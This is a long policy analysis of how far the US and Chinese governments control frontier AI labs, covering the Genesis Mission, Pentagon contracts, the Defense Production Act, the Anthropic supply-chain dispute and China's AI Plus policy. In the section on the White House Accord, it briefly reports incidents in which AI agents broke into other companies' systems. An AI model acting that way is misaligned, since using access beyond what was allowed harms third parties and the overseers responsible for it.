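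The Manhattan Project had one aim, an atomic bomb, and the commission's program would also have had one, AGI. Genesis has 33 challenges, from fusion power to the analysis of old space data, and MeriTalk reports that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define its success by any single breakthrough. A program like this can spread its money over hundreds of teams, while a race to a single capability would probably have to concentrate it.

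The difference in money is just as large. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in wartime dollars, or roughly $30 billion today. A decade of Genesis at the Senate draft's funding level would cost less than $5 billion in today's money, not counting contributions from other agencies and companies. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for with the Manhattan Project, whereas Congress has openly debated the Genesis budget and refused much of what the White House wanted.

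The Genesis Mission is less secretive than the Manhattan Project, for which the Army hid whole towns and told most workers as little as possible about what they were making. The Energy Department publishes the names of its Genesis projects and the institutions that lead them. In August 2026 it started an initiative for open models, which it advertises to applicants on its program page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Anyone, including a foreign competitor, can download a model with open weights. Japan has joined as a partner in a $1 billion arrangement, according to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. However, the order requires strict vetting of the platform's users and compliance with classification and export rules, and the challenge on designing weapons components will presumably involve classified work.

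General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, and companies such as DuPont built and ran plants to the Army's requirements. Gil has considerable influence over the 17 national laboratories, but the department's *Infrastructure team fact sheet* describes even the platform's infrastructure team as "a federated capability" spread across all of them. He has no comparable influence over OpenAI or Google.

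The comparison to the Manhattan Project is most accurate as history. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as Manhattan Project sites, and the executive order presents the wartime effort as a foundation of the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The comparison is wrong as a description of the Genesis Mission's size or organization.

### What the government has centralized

The order does centralize all the Department of Energy resources used for the mission, which the energy secretary must integrate into "a secure, unified platform". Other agencies are to contribute suitable data and equipment. Until now, each laboratory has had its own computers, datasets and ways of granting access. If the platform works, a researcher at one laboratory could train a model on another's data and test the result with instruments at a third. This could matter a great deal for science, because much of the data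 exists nowhere else.

The frontier laboratories are outside this arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep their model weights, staff and data centers, and each decides what to train next. All four can supply the platform without sharing anything with one another. Only merging rival laboratories, not the government's own resources, would raise the leading-project share.

| Part of the mission | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions | Stage | Position |
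|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory platform | Mostly government, with partner contributions | Mostly government, some leased machines | Energy Department and its laboratories | Federal data and laboratory computing | User vetting, classification, export rules | Operating by November 2026 | Outside frontier AI |
| Frontier companies' models and computing credits | Companies and government | Companies | Companies | None | Terms of each agreement | Funded | Purchase |
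| Argonne center | Mostly private investors, as planned | Not stated | Not stated | None so far | Not stated | Announced | Too early to score |

The main score is therefore "purchase," even though companies are donating part of what the government receives. Grading the whole program would produce a higher score, since the department pays for most of the research and sets its priorities. Lux would also look like "joint direction" if it were a frontier machine, because the laboratory leases and operates it, AMD shares the cost, and the two divide its time.

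### Could it become the shell of a national project?

If the government decided to start a national AGI project quickly, Genesis could save it months of work by providing an institution to house the project. The mission already has a director with direct access to the White House and signed agreements with most of the frontier laboratories. The national laboratories have secure sites, experience with classified research and a combined staff of about 40,000. The department is also the landlord of the federal data-center sites in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina. The order requires the department to draft standard model-sharing agreements and to list any new legal powers it needs in the annual report to the president.

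This fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the government will do little until a shock. If he is right, the small 2026 budget is a poor guide to what Congress would approve after an AI system attacked critical infrastructure.

But the Genesis Mission lacks the frontier chips, model weights and several thousand specialists that a national project needs most. The Energy Department would have to get them from companies, and the current agreements don't oblige anyone to provide them. The department's own computers couldn't take over a frontier training run. The mission also rests on an executive order that the next president could revoke. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that the mission needs a bipartisan law and more research money from Congress to last. If the White House wanted a merged project quickly, it might well leave the researchers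 in the companies' data centers, as the government does in *AI 2027*, and use the Energy Department only for security and power.

The program's language is a poor guide to its direction. In July 2026 the department still described its projects as AI for science. By October it was calling the same kind of work "Super Intelligence", including a particle physics calculation and a platform for managing geothermal reservoirs. The program's funding and purpose hadn't changed.

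Several other developments would be real evidence. Congress could make frontier AI part of the mission's purpose, or appropriate tens of billions of dollars for it. The department could sign a contract that reserves a large part of a company's computing power, or gives officials a say in which models it trains. It could require security clearances for the companies' researchers or end the release of open models. The strongest sign would be two or more frontier laboratories training a single model together under the department's direction, which would count as consolidation wherever the chips were located.

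Argonne's center is the most likely place for an early sign that Genesis is moving from purchase to joint direction, because it is the only planned Genesis machine known to be roughly the right size and its terms are still open. The laboratory has asked for ideas on how to govern the center and who might reserve its capacity. If universities and hospitals get most of the time, the center will be a large scientific computer. Genesis would move to joint direction if a contract gave most of the time to one AI company and the department helped choose what that company trains.

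## US contracts, ownership stakes and compulsory powers

In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI 2027* predicted only one such contract, in late 2026. Under a contract, the laboratory still decides what it builds. But the government also has compulsory powers, and in February 2026 it threatened to use one against Anthropic.

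### The Pentagon's agreements with four laboratories

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement on June 16, 2025, and the other three on July 14. OpenAI's was a prototype agreement under Other Transaction Authority, the legal form that *AI 2027* uses for OpenBrain. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement of the same type. The $200 million figure is a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI.

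None of the announcements mentions a priority rating, whereas OpenBrain's contract has the highest rating. The Pentagon could have rated the agreements without publicizing it. But a rating would matter mainly if a laboratory needed chips or power that other customers had already ordered, and these agreements pay for software and engineering.

The real contracts therefore came more than a year before the scenario's, but they were a weaker measure. If the Pentagon spent all $800 million, that would still be less than 1 percent of what Stargate's partners planned to spend in an average year. The four contracts also have equal ceilings, so they give no laboratory an advantage over its rivals. The scenario's contract matters mostly because the White House later uses it to impose security clearances and eventually an Oversight Committee. Whether a real laboratory would accept new terms from its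 military customer was not tested until 2026.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president require a company to accept a defense order and fill it ahead of others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, orders rated DO go before ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX go before both DO and commercial orders. If a cloud company had promised its next 50,000 chips to a commercial customer and the Pentagon placed a DX order for computing time on them, the company would have to serve the Pentagon first, and the act would protect it from a lawsuit by that customer over the delay. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

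The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. To control the civilian market for a material this way, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption. Presidents have rarely allocated anything since the Cold War. The White House plan in *AI 2027* to move rivals' data centers to OpenBrain would depend on this power.

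A separate provision lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it to impose the reporting duties in his 2023 executive order. Critics objected that Congress had meant it for surveys of industrial capacity, and that Biden was using it to regulate a technology. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the objection.

The act also lets the president use loans, purchase commitments and similar tools to expand production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that in October 2026 Trump invoked the act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. In a related step, summarized by the law firm Akin in *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), the president declared domestic petroleum capacity essential to national defense and waived some of the law's usual requirements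 for funding it. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. Its use for fuel suggests that a president would readily call AI a defense matter too, but it is much less certain that the courts would let him take over a model or a data center.

With a model, the main problem is that the government may want something the company doesn't sell. Commerce's rules let a company reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A laboratory could argue that a version of its model without safety restrictions is a different product, and that its limits on use are part of its regular terms. The government could reply that the underlying model is the same, or it could rewrite the rules, since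 the statute is broader than they are. The laboratory might then argue that forcing it to retrain a model violates its freedom of speech, or that Congress would have said so more clearly if it had wanted to let presidents redesign commercial software.

Data centers fit the statute better, because its definition of facilities includes most kinds of buildings. But ordering a company to serve certain customers doesn't transfer ownership. The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. If a president permanently allocated all of one laboratory's computing power to its competitor, the owner would probably call it a seizure and demand compensation. A temporary order for a fraction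 of the capacity would be easier to defend.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to put its models on classified government networks. It prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon demanded that the company accept "all lawful use" without these limits.

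On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He said the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the DPA to force the company to remove the limits. He called the threats contradictory because one treated the company's model, Claude, as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

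The government carried out only the first threat. On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the department to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

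Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws:

- **California.** On August 27 a federal district court set aside the designation under the first law, which requires an "adversary" to engage in sabotage or subversion. Good-faith enforcement of contract terms didn't qualify, the court held. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
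- **Washington, D.C.** On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by 2 to 1. This law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

In the Washington case, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. According to lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

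This reasoning could apply to the whole industry, because every major laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests. In its October 13 petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

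The government opposed the petition on November 18, telling the court that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court to settle, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the prediction is a reason not to treat the September ruling as final.

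In the meantime, the exclusion applies to Pentagon work, not the whole federal government, and Anthropic has kept its two limits. The Pentagon acted as a very powerful customer that switched suppliers and made its contractors do the same. This can hurt a company badly, but it gives officials no say in what Anthropic trains. A DPA order to change Claude would have given them that say, and would have counted as joint direction.

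Officials threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic 18 months before the White House prepares to use it in *AI 2027*. But they wanted to remove limits on a model's military use, and showed no interest in giving Anthropic's computing power to anyone else. The Pentagon had little need to test a doubtful legal theory, because OpenAI was available the same night. Competition among the laboratories let the government get what it wanted without taking control of any of them.

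### The Intel stake and the revenue from chip exports

In August 2025 the government became a major shareholder in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. It paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the common stock and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from grants that earlier programs had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from doing so.

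The government's stake in Intel gives it almost no influence over AI development. Frontier laboratories train mainly on chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, most of them manufactured in Taiwan. The stake would matter more if Intel began making a large share of these chips, but the government has promised to vote with Intel's board, so it still couldn't decide which laboratory gets them.

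The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from two AI chips sold to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's faster H200 to China in return for 25 percent.

The legal basis for the 15 percent share was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging fees for license applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. In January 2026 the administration put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips entering the United States, including H200s on their way to China, so it could collect the money as an import duty.

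These payments give the government income from chip sales but no control over American laboratories. Its power to license exports is much more important, but the direct effect of that power is on which chips Chinese companies can buy. It could also affect American developers indirectly, because while supply is short, chips sold to China are unavailable to American companies.

Trump has talked about extending the Intel model to AI laboratories. In June 2026 he told reporters that executives would visit the White House to discuss "a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). In July reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he answered,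 "I might."

At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government put into Intel. If the terms matched those of the government's Intel stake, OpenAI would still make every decision about training and release. A voting agreement or a board seat would be a better indication of government control than the size of the stake.

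### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump had recently begun calling AI "super intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to do the same, so the term in the title means AI in general rather than a particular level of capability.

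The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The voluntary accord followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls such self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation" and asks for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal liability.

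On December 3, officials met the signers to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, and these steps give officials no power to approve or stop a training run.

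On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. He shares the leadership with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

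The force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, although its title and the intelligence chief in charge could lead people to mistake it for the start of a national project. Clayton is a lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force's first task is to write a report within 120 days, by around February 2027, on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role.

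*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October the force had started work and told the laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." A coordinating body needs an agency with legal powers to enforce such a warning. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, so a laboratory that promised an audit and skipped it might face a case even though the accord isn't binding. Michael's department has already acted against a supplier.

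The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's job is to coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors, advise on legislation and serve as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It targets foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It is also meant to support innovation "without burdensome regulation", which is closer to the AI Action Plan than to government command of AI laboratories.

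### Proposals to nationalize the laboratories

Calls for public ownership became more common in 2026, mostly from outside the administration. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in AI companies such as OpenAI. The shares would go into a public wealth fund to spread the profits. Altman asked to meet him and said he supported public equity but not at 50 percent, according to people who described the conversation to Cappelletti and Kim.

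Other supporters care more about power than profits. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Aschenbrenner compares AI to nuclear weapons for much the same reason, although he wants the government to win a race with China. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalizing parts of the industry.

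Khanna (2026) replies to them in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee that also sets up places to test new tools safely. A government that owned the leading laboratory would have to judge the safety of its own product, which is a problem for anyone who wants nationalization for safety's sake. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major revolution in information technology has brought demands for central control, always in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That pattern doesn't rule out AI being more dangerous than earlier technologies.

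A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the government control over AI development without ownership. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican Congress. If it passed, the government would have far more control over AI than the scenarios assume for 2026, but would use it to slow the laboratories down.

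Neither of Sanders's proposals would merge the laboratories. A public fund that owned half of several rivals could perhaps push them to combine later, depending on its voting rights, but the plan is meant to share wealth. In *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's Project, the government merges laboratories to protect an American lead. The prominent American proposals of 2026 mostly aim at safety or sharing the profits, and the administration, which wants speed, has so far preferred to leave the laboratories separate.

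### Which powers the government has used

The government's use of a power is stronger evidence of centralization than a threat to use it. Merely holding a power is the weakest evidence, since the DPA has been law since 1950. In the table, "used" means the government has acted on the power, even if a court later limited it.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions | Power and stage | Position |
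|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements of 2025 | Government, up to $200 million each | Companies | Companies, within contract terms | None | Security rules for classified work | Used; operating, with Anthropic since excluded | Purchase |
| DPA order to change a model | Government, for what it orders | Company | Government and company | None | Not stated | Held and threatened, not used | Joint direction, if used |
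| DPA allocation of rivals' compute | Not stated | Companies | Government | Rivals' compute | Not stated | Held, with doubtful legal reach | Consolidation, if used |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | No public payment | Anthropic | Anthropic for its models, Pentagon for its suppliers | None | Contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work | Used; operating while litigation continues | Purchase, withdrawn |
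| Intel stake | Government, $8.9 billion | Government holds about 9.9 percent | Intel's board | None | None on AI research | Used; operating | Outside frontier AI |
| Share of chip exports to China | Chip sellers | Companies | Government licenses sales | None | Export controls | Used; ordered through a tariff | Outside frontier AI |
| White House Accord | Companies | Companies | Companies | None | Voluntary audits and controls | No compulsory power; announced | Facilitation at most |
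| Super Intelligence Force | Government | Owns no laboratory | Coordinates agencies | None | Calls for incident reports | No direct power over laboratories; operating | Too early to score |

The accord gets the lowest position because companies still make the decisions, although it doesn't remove any obstacles for them. The exclusion of Anthropic is the hardest to place because the government coerced the company but ended up less involved in its work than before. A scorer who gave more weight to pressure than to results could put it at joint direction. Joint direction would become the better score if another laboratory changed what it trains its models to refuse in order to avoid the same treatment.

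## China's AI Plus policy

On August 26, 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published instructions to all ministries and provinces on spreading AI through the economy. The policy is called AI Plus because it adds AI to existing sectors, as in "AI plus manufacturing". In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits to the AGI race in mid-2026. AI Plus is therefore good public evidence of what China's government wanted from AI less than a year before the scenario has it change course.

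### What the State Council asked for

The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The State Council (2025) lists uses in these fields including crop breeding, medical diagnosis, AI tutors, disaster warnings, companionship for the elderly and research in philosophy. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", but it sets no numerical target for this goal.

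In the section on models, the State Council supports basic research, several competing technical approaches, and cheaper ways to train and run models, but sets no target for their size or capability. On data, it wants better datasets, payment for the people who supply them, and the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects. On computing, it calls for better AI chips, very large computing clusters, and a national network that makes computing power affordable for everyone. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. It also promises more public money and procurement, but the document gives no amounts.

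### How the instructions take effect

The State Council calls the document "opinions". In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes opinions as one half of a "call-and-response". The leadership signals that a technology matters, and officials respond with projects because they expect better evaluations and faster promotion. After the 2017 national AI plan, for example, a district police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people, and an economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. An American law, by contrast, usually specifies who must do what, under which authority and with how much money.

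Officials' other incentives also favor practical uses of AI. Superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. A factory that adopts AI can help with several of these measures within one official's term, while a long-term AGI project probably can't.

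The Party can mobilize state-owned firms more easily than other companies, but Sheehan doubts they are good at adopting new technology. Many rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but he cites a later assessment that the adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow".

He also doubted that local governments could afford their usual response. Government revenue had fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, and investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. The richest regions, where most AI companies are, had stronger finances. Private funding has recovered since he wrote. By March 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public, and some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent, according to Paul Triolo in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

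### What ministries and provinces did next

The ministries responded within weeks with an AI plan for the energy sector. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, also published a roadmap for smart devices and agents, according to MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents*. In January 2026 eight agencies, including the industry ministry, issued a plan for manufacturing. They want three to five general-purpose models in wide use in factories by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The target of three to five models suggests that the government is not preparing to merge its laboratories behind one champion.

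Provinces turned the policy into goals they already knew how to pursue. China Electronics News (2026) reported in February that Zhejiang wants its larger makers of AI devices to earn over 500 billion yuan by 2027, and that Shandong wants about 400 billion yuan in 2026. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, offers companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

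In March 2026 the government's annual work report promised to "advance and expand the AI Plus Initiative" (China Daily, 2026). The same month, the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. American Affairs puts the increase at nearly fivefold, so the two must have counted the older plan differently. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the earlier plan as using AI mainly to upgrade manufacturing and services, while the recommendations for the new one extend it to science, culture, public services and government.

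The new plan includes a section on AI Plus and calls for very large computing clusters, AI agents and robots. Triolo notes that the plan also calls on the country to "explore" the development of AGI. The AI Plus policy had not mentioned AGI.

### What "penetration" means

The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate, and interpretations differ. Kong and Li read it as the penetration of AI-native devices and agents. American Affairs treats the 70 percent figure as a measure of how deeply AI is integrated into the six fields. Another translation of the State Council text refers to "applications such as" smart devices and agents, which could include other software.

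Whether China meets the target can depend on what is counted. Suppose people keep their phones for three years, total sales are steady, and AI phones make up 20 percent of sales in 2025, 50 percent in 2026 and 80 percent in 2027. Penetration in 2027 would be 80 percent if measured by sales but 50 percent if measured by phones in use. The State Council's examples of smart devices also include cars, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. It doesn't say how to combine these with agents, which are software, so a household with an AI phone and a factory run by agents might each count as one user.

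China Electronics News (2026) reported in May that the industry ministry and other agencies had introduced national standards that define AI devices, grade them and explain how to test them. The standards should let officials agree on what an AI phone is, but officials would still need to choose whether to count sales, devices in use, people or companies.

Measurement lagged behind the targets, as in the southwestern city of Chongqing, which still had to build the system for monitoring its main AI indicators. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan of July 2026, repeats the goal of over 90 percent penetration by 2030 but leaves the 2025 starting value blank. It also labels this target "expected", meaning that officials aren't bound to reach it. The only two binding indicators, out of 13, measure how much illegal material training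 data contains and how much of a model's output passes inspection.

National statistics offer only a rough measure of adoption. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), part of a twice-yearly series on internet use in China, covers generative AI, but data on internet users don't measure how many factories run agents. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, argues that the targets signal to officials and companies where to put their effort. She would rather judge the policy by productivity per worker. The exact adoption rate hardly matters for a comparison with AGI scenarios, because a country could reach 90 percent with cheap models on ordinary phones.

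### Is China racing to AGI?

Sheehan thinks the stated goals of AI Plus are mostly the real goals of China's leaders. The opinions contain little about frontier models, and he expects the policy to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilize scarce money, chips and talent. Its focus on applications therefore suggests that they are the priority. Johanna Costigan likewise writes in DigiChina that officials have steered Chinese companies toward uses of today's AI, while American debate follows laboratory leaders' predictions about AGI. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the conference reports by Graylin and colleagues, argues that by committing to openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

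Others find that China is pursuing both diffusion and frontier AI. American Affairs notes that the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, two leading model developers, say their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. It argues that the central government hasn't settled on one approach and is supporting several. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and the US AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and the Chinese plan uses military language about storming "heavily fortified positions". Chongqing's plan supports an institute working on AGI, although the city also wants the institute's technology used in hospitals, schools and emergency services.

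The view that China is pursuing both diffusion and AGI fits the evidence better than the view that it is focused on diffusion, which relies heavily on AI Plus. The five-year plan mentioned AGI seven months after that policy. But an instruction to "explore" AGI is weak evidence of a race. The more ambitious statements come from company founders, whose idea of AGI may also be more modest than the American one. Alvin Graylin, who met developers at the Shanghai conference, reports that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. In this account, China looks rather like the United States, in that private laboratories pursue AGI while the government mostly promotes AI in general.

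A secret program is harder to rule out. Sheehan takes seriously the analyst Julian Gewirtz's suggestion that China's talk of applications could be meant to hide AGI work. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Irene Zhang recalls that China kept its early nuclear and missile work secret and built hidden industrial cities in the 1960s. She adds that no outsider has a confident estimate of China's AI compute. However, China has few star AI researchers and they know one another, so it would be hard to move many of them into a secret laboratory unnoticed. The program in *AI 2027* would be even harder to hide, because China's best-known AI companies pool their work in it.

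### What happened in mid-2026

The AI Plus opinions contain no order for AI companies to share research or gather their chips at one site, a step that *AI 2027* places in mid-2026. The public behavior of China's laboratories that summer does not suggest that they had received such an order either. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights anyone can download, just before the Shanghai conference in July. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories were still training their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they used through partners abroad.

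President Xi Jinping spoke at the conference for the first time, praising openness and calling for AI to remain under human control. The speech is weaker evidence than the companies' conduct. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suspects Xi meant it to reassure foreigners, like his defense of free trade at Davos in 2017, which in Schneider's view preceded a campaign of economic coercion.

On public evidence, *AI 2027*'s forecast for mid-2026 was wrong about both the commitment and the merger, though both could still happen later. ChinaTalk's staff described three scenarios for what Beijing would do once a Chinese model matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. A cofounder of Zhipu had predicted such a model by the end of 2026. In the most extreme scenario, the state keeps the full model for itself and helps persuade other developers to hand their computing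 power to Zhipu. That would closely resemble the merger in *AI 2027*.

Schneider gave this outcome a 15 percent chance, and two colleagues gave it 10 and 20 percent. Schneider thinks Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce breakthroughs on its own. Zhang considered this outcome the most likely of the three, at 45 percent, because of China's history of secret strategic projects. These are informal guesses about how Beijing would respond to a dangerous model, whereas in *AI 2027* Beijing acts without that trigger.

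### Signs of closer control over the laboratories

The most important reported change is at DeepSeek, which Graylin describes as "partially state-owned". He says its valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. Schneider also refers to an investment in DeepSeek. Their accounts make it fairly credible that the state has a stake, but neither analyst identifies the investor, the size of the stake or any voting rights. The claim that the government controls DeepSeek would need much better evidence.

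Graylin adds that central and local governments are seeking shares in other AI startups too, and that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could hurt them there. If startups can refuse, the government has to negotiate for the shares. This account is based on one observer's conversations and doesn't name Moonshot, so it doesn't establish that the state has a stake in that company.

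The reports about restricting foreign access to models are better sourced. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with large technology companies. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the Reuters report, future models could be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". But laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to stop releasing model weights. He suggests that they may not have been told, that officials may disagree, or that the planned limits may be narrower than a general move to closed models. The leaders might also have been reluctant to admit pressure to a foreign visitor. The reports are good evidence of discussions in Beijing, but the controls haven't yet reached the "announced" stage.

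The government's control over model releases seems mostly informal. The government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test frontier models, but Triolo sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. ChinaTalk's analysts say developers speak regularly with regulators and would probably seek informal approval for a dangerous model. This prediction is plausible, but no documented case supports it.

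ChinaTalk's fictional scenario also includes researchers who must surrender their passports, but this isn't evidence of real travel limits. Real limits would affect the answer on restrictions but wouldn't show who chooses what to train.

Compulsory sharing of research would matter more, because the merger in *AI 2027* begins that way. AI Plus instead encourages openness with rewards. A company that publishes its model shares it with the whole world, not just Chinese rivals, and keeps its own chips and plans. The five-year plan is also some evidence against a forced merger. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy writing, says in DigiChina that the plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical approaches and partners in state-funded projects.

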